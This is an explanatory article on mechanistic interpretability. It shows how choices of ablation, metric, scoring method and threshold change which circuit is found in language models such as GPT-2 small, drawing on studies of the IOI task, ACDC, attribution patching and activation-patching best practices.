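# How the choice of ablation, metric and threshold changes which circuit is found in a neural network

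## How a circuit is found and where its boundary comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a trained neural network's outputs in terms of the network's internal parts. Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour that a language model performs reliably, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. They call that part a circuit, meaning a subgraph of the model's components and connections that they claim is responsible for the behaviour.

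A researcher draws the boundary of a circuit by disabling components of the network, measuring how much the output changes, and keeping those whose removal changes it enough. Nothing inside the network marks where the circuit ends, so the researcher has to choose how to disable components, what to measure and how large a change is enough.

### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It outputs a list of logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which another function converts into probabilities. Between input and output, each token position has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability research publication, describes the architecture as a series of blocks, each with an attention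 layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back to the stream. An attention layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. An MLP layer transforms the information at a single position.

Because every component adds its output to the same running total, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, in which the nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is the path by which one node's output reaches a later node. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in most of the classic experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Giving each head separate inputs for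 its query, key and value reproduces this count: 31,320 edges end in heads, 1,014 in MLP blocks and 157 at the output. (The query and key determine which positions a head reads from, and the value determines what information it moves from them.)

Switching off an edge alters the input of only one destination, while switching off a node alters the input of everything downstream, so a circuit made of edges is a more specific claim than one made of nodes. Researchers can also use nodes as small as single neurons, or count the same head at two token positions as two nodes.

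### A task and a pair of prompts

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied indirect object identification, or the IOI task, in GPT-2 small. A clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour, looks like this:

> When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". A corrupted prompt is a near copy in which the right answer changes or disappears:

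> When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

Now neither John nor Mary is the obvious recipient, and the model rates the two about equally. Hanna and colleagues used this kind of corruption, while Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. The choice matters because comparing two prompts can only reveal components that respond to what differs between them. Both prompts above are in English and call for a name next, so comparing them doesn't reveal the components that handle English or predict that some name comes next.

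GPT-2 small does the task well. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

### Activation patching, run by run

An activation is the value a component computes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces one such value with the value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which for the IOI task goes as follows.

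1. The clean run. Give the model the clean prompt and record its logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. The corrupted run. Give it the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. The patched run. Give it the clean prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the corrupted run. Everything downstream computes as usual from the altered value. Record the logits again.

If Mary's lead over John shrinks in the patched run, the answer depended on something in that activation. The researcher then repeats the third run for each remaining component.

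This version starts from a working model and destroys signals to find what breaks it. The patch can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, which restores a signal. Destroying a signal shows that a component was necessary for the behaviour, while restoring one shows that it was sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both carry the clean signal. Destroying either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Suppose instead that C needs only one of them. Destroying A alone then changes nothing because B is enough, and a researcher who only destroys signals one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) ran all its experiments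 in the restoring direction and left the comparison with the other direction for later.

To test a whole circuit rather than a single component, researchers usually keep the clean prompt and disable everything outside the circuit at once. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. With every edge in the circuit this is just the clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. One can also feed in the corrupted prompt and restore only the circuit's components, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the clean signal can then travel along edges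 that are not in the circuit.

### Ablations and metrics

Ablating a component means switching it off. Zero ablation replaces its activation with zeros, mean ablation with the average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with the activation on a corrupted prompt, as in the patched run above. Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, while the other two keep whatever stays constant across prompts. For this reason, Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

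The metric is the number that measures the effect. For the IOI task the usual one is the logit difference,

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on it. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56}\approx 35$). A component that raises both names equally leaves the logit difference where it was. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, covers the whole output instead. If $P_M(t)$ is the full model's probability for token $t$ and $P_C(t)$ the probability when only the circuit is intact, then

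$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_M(t)\,\log\frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows with any departure from the full model, whether the circuit gives Mary too little or too much probability or changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to either name. Other studies use the probability of the right answer, or accuracy.

Faithfulness is how closely the model's output survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A common measure is the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

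$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}}}.$$

This percentage can exceed 100%, for instance when a circuit leaves out components that normally lower the right answer's score. It can also fall below zero, when the circuit scores the wrong name above the right one.

Hanna and colleagues instead normalise the circuit's score $m$ as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. If the corrupted prompt leaves the model undecided, $b'$ is near zero and the two formulas give nearly the same result. They differ when the corruption reverses the answer, as when "keys" becomes "key" and the verb should change from "are" to "is". With $b'=-b$, a circuit that has no preference ($m=0$) gets 50% on the second formula and 0% on the first, so a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret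 without knowing which formula produced it.

### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits by hand, patching paths between heads and examining what each head attends to. They found 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads use the output of Previous Token Heads to produce much the same signal. Four S-Inhibition Heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three Name Mover Heads then copy the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the logit for "Mary".

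Wang and colleagues found the remaining class unexpectedly, when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. These heads do not normally do the copying. They are in the circuit because they do it when the Name Mover Heads are knocked out, so their membership depends on the experiment as much as on the task.

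For the overall test the group mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87%. The MLP blocks stayed intact throughout, because the study concerned attention heads only. (Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.)

Faithfulness alone could not settle whether the list of heads was right. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but a description that names only one misses half of what the model does. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. Random knockouts revealed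 no serious failure, but a search for the worst case found a set of heads whose removal left the circuit and model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. More than one set of heads also passed the faithfulness test. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, and the larger circuit was no closer.

### Automated discovery

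Work by hand on this scale is slow, and several methods now automate the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the general pattern, which has three steps. First, score each edge on each pair of prompts by how much the metric changes when the edge takes its corrupted value:

$$S(e,x,x') = \text{metric}_{\text{patched}} - \text{metric}_{\text{clean}}.$$

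The next step is to combine each edge's scores over all the prompt pairs, usually by taking the mean. The last step is to apply a selection rule. The simplest rule keeps every edge whose combined score has an absolute value above a threshold $\tau$.

Averaging over prompts already loses information. An edge that matters a lot on a tenth of the prompts can have the same mean as one that matters slightly on all of them, and an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half can average to zero. The resulting circuit therefore describes the model's behavior over the whole set of prompts and may not describe its behavior on any one of them.

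*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which merges scoring and cutting into a single pass. ACDC starts with the full graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, using resample ablation, and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises, averaged over the prompts. If the rise is smaller than $\tau$, it removes the edge permanently. It then tests later edges in a model that lacks the edges already removed, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of the experiments. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found.

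Testing each edge by actual patching is expensive. By the count of Méloux and colleagues it takes two forward passes per edge per prompt, which for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts comes to about 65 million. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the scores from gradients instead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that this linear approximation needs just two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

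$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed, so that higher means worse. In words: how far the activation would move, times how steeply the loss responds at the clean starting point. The researcher then keeps, say, the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

If the loss is flat at the starting point, the edge scores near zero even when moving the whole way to the corrupted value would change the output a lot. KL divergence is the extreme case, because the unpatched clean run is compared with itself, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. To address this, Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (IG for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. Five points were enough in practice.

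Changing only the estimator changed which edges were in the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and little else works without that edge. EAP-IG ranked it highly. On the IOI task with logit difference as the metric, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from actual patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

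A circuit's discovery settings are the prompts, ablation, metric, scoring method and threshold used to find it. Changing any of them may change which edges the circuit includes.

### Comparing two circuits

To say how different two such sets are, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. If two circuits of four edges each have two edges in common, they contain six distinct edges between them, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33, although each circuit shares half its edges with the other. A difference in size also limits the index. A circuit of 50 edges that lies wholly inside one of 100 gets only 0.5.

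How similar two circuits appear also depends on whether their nodes or their edges are compared. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), two subgraphs for the IOI task had a Jaccard index of 0.64 by nodes and 0.04 by edges. The search method favored subgraphs with few edges but not few nodes, so high node overlap was to be expected.

### What "the same circuit" can mean

Wang and colleagues also tested the model on sentences outside the original templates. They inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did no harm. With the extra "Mary", the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to her second mention, which was not part of the researchers' description of the circuit. It is unclear whether the model uses the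 same circuit for the new sentences as for the old ones.

The question can be read structurally or functionally. On the structural reading, one runs discovery again on the new input and computes an overlap score between the components of the old and new circuits. On the functional reading, one keeps the old circuit, ablates everything else, and computes a faithfulness score for how well the circuit reproduces the model's output on the new input. This is called a transfer test, because a circuit found on one kind of input runs on another. A faithful circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes, so if the full model outputs "John" where the correct answer is "Mary", the circuit should output "John" too.

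Hanna and colleagues measured node overlap between circuits for a range of tasks, and how faithful each circuit was when run on another circuit's task. The two measures had a correlation of 0.86, but they were less closely related at intermediate values. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should give "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it did better on the other task.

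The functional test can also miss circuits that the model uses. In the toy model with two parallel circuits, either one reproduces the output on every input, so the test doesn't reveal that the full model is also using the other. Anyone who says that a new input runs through the same circuit as the inputs already tested therefore needs to specify which of the two claims they are making, under which discovery settings, and what evidence would be enough to accept it.

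## The view that the ablation method defines the task

Circuits may vary with the ablation because each ablation defines a different task. Miller and colleagues take this view and conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine which circuit is best. The prompts define only part of the task, and the researcher defines the rest by choosing an ablation.

The values that replace ablated activations can carry information, and the circuit does not have to compute anything they already supply. In the IOI task, the next word is always a name. If the replacement values come from other prompts of the same kind, they still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit also has to compute that a name comes next.

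The strongest version of this view holds that two ablation methods define two tasks. A researcher with unlimited data, exact scores and a complete understanding of the network would therefore still find a different circuit with each method, so measurement error would not explain the difference.

### Two components and three ablations

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference on every prompt, while component B adds 2 on clean prompts and subtracts 2 on corrupted ones. The reference set for mean ablation has equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, so B's mean contribution is 0. A researcher ablates each component on clean prompts and keeps it in the circuit if the logit difference falls by at least 2.5.

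| Ablation | A becomes | Fall from ablating A | B becomes | Fall from ablating B | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | neither |
| Resample | 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 | B |

Zero and resample ablation produce circuits that don't overlap, and mean ablation produces an empty circuit, even though the network, prompts, metric and cutoff are the same.

Part of this disagreement is only a matter of scale. Mean and resample ablation both rank B above A, and with a cutoff of 1.5 both would keep only B. Zero ablation ranks A first whatever the cutoff. The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If the set held only corrupted prompts, B's mean would be −2, and mean ablation would give the same result as resample ablation.

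The ablation also changes how faithful a given circuit appears. If A and B are the only components, the full model's logit difference on a clean prompt is 5. A circuit containing only B recovers 2 of the 5, or 40%, under zero ablation. Under mean or resample ablation it recovers 100%, because A's replacement value still contributes 3. A circuit containing only A recovers 60% under zero or mean ablation, but 20% under resample ablation, because B's replacement value contributes −2.

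### Six choices in every ablation

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to define an ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or learned features |
| Component | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | zero, mean, resample, or values from a run with random noise added to the input |
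| Token positions | all positions, or only specific ones |
| Direction | destroy the clean signal, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

Ablating whole paths is the most specific test, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the study leaves them out.

What counts as a good result depends on whether the researcher destroys or restores the clean signal, and whether they do it inside or outside the circuit. Performance should hold up if they destroy the signal everywhere outside the circuit, and collapse if they destroy it inside. During a corrupted run, restoring the clean signal inside the circuit should bring the right answer back, while restoring it only outside should not.

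Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier studies made these six choices and found that no two had used the same combination. For example, Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit by mean-ablating heads at specific token positions, while Conmy and colleagues resample-ablated edges at all positions. The studies also used different metrics, which are not among the six choices.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

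Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed only how it was tested. Some combinations of test settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. They argue that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

Switching from ablating nodes to ablating edges had a large effect. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. In that test, heads in the circuit still receive each other's output along every connection, including those the circuit leaves out, such as the ones from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. The test therefore covers a larger circuit than the one described. When Miller and colleagues ablated the omitted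 edges too, the average recovery rose to nearly 150%, according to their blog post on the study, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name considerably more strongly than the full model does. They find this worrying because the edge test at specific token positions best matches the original hypothesis.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when ablating nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the scores. Prompts that open with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") scored higher than prompts that open with the other name.

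Faithfulness rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to compute the mean. According to the paper, the original test used about seven prompts for each sentence template, but Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the 87%. They suspect an oversight in the code, since the public implementation divides the specified number of prompts among all the templates. They hypothesize that a mean over so few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names, while a mean over many erases the information about names.

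The order of averaging changes the result too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. The alternative is to take the percentage on each prompt and then average:

$$100\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}}]}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 100\times\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}}}\right].$$

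Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The first formula divides the circuit's average, 3, by the model's, 3.5, which gives 86%. The second averages the ratios for each prompt, 67% and 200%, which gives 133%. The second formula also gave substantially higher figures on the real data. A reviewer had raised the point, and the reply was that the two formulas must agree because averaging is linear. Miller and colleagues point out that this is wrong, since an average of ratios does not generally equal the ratio of the averages.

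They call the second formula more natural, but when the full model scores the two names almost equally on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage can be enormous. This probably explains why a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The first formula avoids this problem as long as the full model's average is well away from zero, as it is on the IOI task.

Even the middle half of the prompts, which excludes those extremes, had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, with scores far above 100% offsetting scores below zero. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

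These results make it hard to treat 87% as a property of the circuit alone. They are weaker evidence that the ablation defines the task, because several of them have other explanations. Miller and colleagues hold that a researcher who specifies a circuit by its edges should test it by its edges, so in their view that choice has a right answer. The size of the reference set is a sampling problem, and the order of averaging is a question of how to summarise the scores. Only some of the choices, above all the replacement value, directly affect what the circuit has to compute. All the tests also used a circuit that somebody had already found, so the IOI experiments don't show that a different test would have led the researchers to a different circuit, although this is plausible.

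### Python docstrings and athletes

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on two other published circuits. One is from a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's arguments. After ":param", the model has to supply the name of the next argument. The original test ablated whole heads with resampled values, and the circuit gave the right name on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. The circuit's description also specified the token positions at which each part operates, but the test did not use them. When Miller and colleagues did use them, the score dropped sharply, which suggests that much of the circuit's computation took place at positions outside its description. On the IOI task, taking positions into account had raised the score. In the edge test of the docstring circuit, mean ablation gave much higher scores than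 resample ablation.

The other circuit comes from a Google DeepMind study of how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompt first states that Tiger Woods plays golf and then names another athlete, whose sport is baseball, basketball or American football. The circuit often picked the right sport under mean ablation, but its accuracy was 0% under resample ablation.

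When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, its score fell to about chance (33%). When they resample-ablated it, the score fell to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always concerned an athlete from a different sport and the replacement values therefore pointed to a specific wrong answer. The circuit's task was easier under mean ablation, when it had to supply the right sport with little competing evidence, than under resample ablation, when it had to outweigh evidence for another sport.

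The original study, by Google DeepMind, used both resample ablation and mean ablation, at different stages. To find the heads that pass the sport to the output, the team replaced activations with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. To simplify the earlier stage, where the model looks up the athlete, the team mean-ablated the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards and one of the MLP layers. Miller and colleagues list resample ablation for this study in their paper's overview of earlier work, but mean ablation in their blog post.

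The original study set out to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the whole circuit, so the zero does not refute it. Miller and colleagues note that ablating the located part itself destroyed performance under both methods.

### A model with a known program

Nobody can check two rival circuits in a trained language model against a known correct answer, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, computes at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

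The model has two layers with one attention head each. The program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP, which leaves the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the second head. The head uses only the positional encoding from this edge, which is the part of the input that marks each token's position in the sequence.

Suppose an edge carries the third token's position, which is the same in every input. If the researcher resamples the edge's activation from another input, the positional information doesn't change and the output stays correct, so the edge doesn't need to be in the circuit. If the researcher sets the activation to zero, the positional information is lost and the model fails, so the edge has to be included. Neither result depends on noisy estimates or on a choice of threshold.

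This had already caused problems when Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and another compiled model to test three automated discovery methods, including ACDC. They counted as correct the edges that the models need under zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. None of the methods fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues instead counted the edges needed under resample ablation, and all three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. They had also adapted two of the methods, which originally ablated nodes, to work on edges. ACDC already worked on edges, so its mismatch with the reference circuits was in the ablation method.

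Researchers often grade new discovery methods by how well they recover published circuits. If a published circuit was found with a different ablation from the one the new method uses, a low grade may result from that difference and be weak evidence about the method's quality.

X-Proportion is the best evidence for the view and also clarifies it. The program shows that the disputed edge carries positions, which are the same for every input, and that the head uses them. The only remaining disagreement is whether reading the positions is part of the task. The ablation settles that question without changing what the model computes.

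### Evidence from later studies

In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) compared zero and mean ablation during circuit discovery. They wanted to reduce GPT-2 small to a smaller model that still performs one task. Their procedure works like ACDC but removes whole nodes instead of single edges. They ran it on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and on predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym.

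On all three tasks, zero ablation generally kept more components than mean ablation at the same threshold. On the acronym task, zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation, with all the MLP blocks left in place, produced a model 33% smaller that answered every validation prompt correctly using just two attention heads. The zero-ablation results also varied more from run to run.

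García-Carrasco and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that setting a component's activation to zero gives later components inputs unlike any they received in training. The later components malfunction, so the procedure keeps the zeroed component to prevent the damage. The second is that the main circuit relies on supporting components. In the acronym task, for example, some heads outside the manually found circuit pass on information about position, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves.

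The second explanation is the X-Proportion result in a trained model, and it fits the view of Miller and colleagues well. The first does not, since a larger circuit does not correspond to a larger task if the extra components are included only because zero is an abnormal input for the components after them. We can't tell from the experiment how much each explanation contributes.

Mean ablation can also leave out heads that other researchers consider part of the mechanism. On the IOI task, the reduced models that kept all their MLP blocks reached 100% accuracy with, on average, only 57% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a constant can replace some of the missing heads. Other possible reasons they mention are that some heads contribute very little and that the metric and the order of ablation may affect the result.

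Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models so that a behaviour would fit into fewer edges, in *Circuit Condensation*. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains a small set of added weights to restore the original output. It uses resample ablation throughout. On docstring completion, the resulting circuits had a median accuracy of 0.994.

Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, below the chance score of 0.25. A third, in Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.92. Mean ablation apparently did more than erase information in the first two models, since a circuit that had only lost the answer should sometimes be right by chance.

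Each model had trained with corrupted-prompt values in the removed edges, which may help explain why some circuits failed with other values. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from untrained copies of the models when those circuits left out a comparable share of the edges. Circuits that still worked under a different ablation generally kept most of the graph. That fits the view that the ablation sets the task, because replacement values supply more of the input when the circuit is smaller.

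A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, argues that anyone who zero- or mean-ablates many nodes in a very large graph can get almost any result with very few nodes left. The search can select ablations that each do serious damage but cancel each other out. A circuit found this way would score well under the ablation used to find it without performing any well-defined task, and it would probably fail under a different ablation. The comment draws on the commenter's experience with pruning such graphs and gives no figures. Still, it identifies a gap in the argument, because even if an ablation defines a task, the model may not solve that task the way the surviving circuit does.

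### Whether a clear question has one correct ablation

When Miller and colleagues presented their work on an online forum, a commenter objected that the right ablation follows once a researcher has stated the question clearly. Someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, the commenter argued, should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was what they had meant by saying that the ablation determines the task.

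Both sides accept that prompts alone do not determine a circuit and that a sufficiently precise question does. They differ in emphasis, because the commenter asks researchers to state their question first and derive the ablation from it, which is stricter than asking them to describe the procedure they used.

A further comment showed that naming the type of ablation is not precise enough. Miller and colleagues had written that zero ablation includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name and that mean ablation excludes it. The commenter objected that averages over general web text should work as well as zeros for including this mechanism, because most web text does not call for a name at that point. Miller and colleagues conceded that their wording was imprecise. Mean ablation defines a task only together with the reference set used to compute the averages, so a researcher who recomputes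 them on a new kind of prompt changes the ablation along with the input.

The comment also suggests a way to distinguish between the two explanations for the larger zero-ablation circuits. A researcher could replace activations with their averages over web text instead of with zeros. This would still remove the task's constant signals, but the averages would be closer to the activations the model normally produces. If the circuit then shrank, the extra components were probably there to prevent damage from abnormal inputs.

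None of this decides between mean and resample ablation. The commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation to resample ablation. Miller and colleagues answered that the two cost the same and that resample ablation biases the model towards a particular corrupted output. The commenter then explained that the ideal would be to average the model's output over all the corrupted inputs. If $x$ stands for the activations in the circuit, $y$ for the replacement values outside it, and $f$ for the resulting output, there are three different quantities:

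$$f(x,\mathbb{E}[y]),\qquad f(x,y)\ \text{for one sampled } y,\qquad \mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)].$$

They correspond to mean ablation, resample ablation with one corrupted prompt, and the commenter's ideal. The first and third would be equal if $f$ were linear in $y$, but neural networks are not linear. For example, if $f(x,y)=\max(0,x+y)$, with $x=1$ and $y$ equally likely to be 2 or −2, mean ablation gives 1, a single resample gives either 3 or 0, and the ideal gives 1.5. Averaging the output over many resamples approaches the ideal, but mean ablation can differ from it however large the reference set is.

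This gives resampling an advantage when a researcher wants the average output over a given distribution, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution. In the athlete task, every corrupted prompt names someone from a different sport, so averaging over more such prompts would still leave evidence against the right answer. Drawing athletes from all three sports would remove most of this bias. A researcher might also want a single neutral background rather than an average over outputs. For instance, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*.

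A researcher can ask whether a circuit can find the answer when the rest of the network favours no option, or whether it can do so when the rest favours a wrong one. Both questions are clear, but they require different replacement values. Choosing between these values requires a reason to care about one question more than the other, and the prompts do not provide one.

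## The view that some ablations and metrics are better than others

Some of the variation between circuits may come from poor methods. An ablation can damage a model in ways unrelated to the task, and a metric can miss components that matter. Miller and colleagues found that the evaluation of the IOI circuit computed the mean used for ablation from too few prompts. On this view, researchers can remove much of the disagreement by avoiding such methods. People who hold this view can accept that researchers use different ablations to answer different questions, but they think some ablations and metrics don't help answer any question of interest.

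Systematic evidence for this view goes back to 2023, when Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda published *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Earlier studies had each tended to use their own metric and method of corrupting prompts. Zhang and Nanda varied these choices while keeping the model and task the same.

### Noise and token replacement

One of Zhang and Nanda's main test cases was factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Meng and colleagues (2022) had concluded that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls such facts in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They had corrupted their prompts with Gaussian noise, adding large random numbers to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar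 one with the same number of tokens, as in "The Colosseum is in".

They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

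Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and restored a window of five layers together, the peak was 1.75 times as high as when they restored the layers one at a time and added up the effects.

They then patched one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts from the IOI task. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while noise detected no Name Mover Heads and two S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the metric to logit difference removed part of this disagreement. Noise then detected as many heads of each class as token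 replacement did, although the full sets of detected heads still differed.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanism as well as removing information, because such inputs never appeared in training. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After token replacement, they show the same pattern with the names swapped. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model without information about which name occurred twice should also divide its attention. Stronger evidence is that restoring the S-Inhibition Heads repaired the logit difference completely after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). One Duplicate Token Head also appeared to hurt performance after noise, although Wang and colleagues had found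 that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. They call their evidence about noise tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

### Probability and logit difference

To compare metrics, Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at every token position. For each metric, they summed the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided this by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token appears more important.

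| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Probability gives the last token more weight than logit difference does under both corruptions. With noise, a researcher who uses probability would conclude that the last token matters most, as Meng and colleagues did, while one who uses logit difference would conclude that the middle tokens do.

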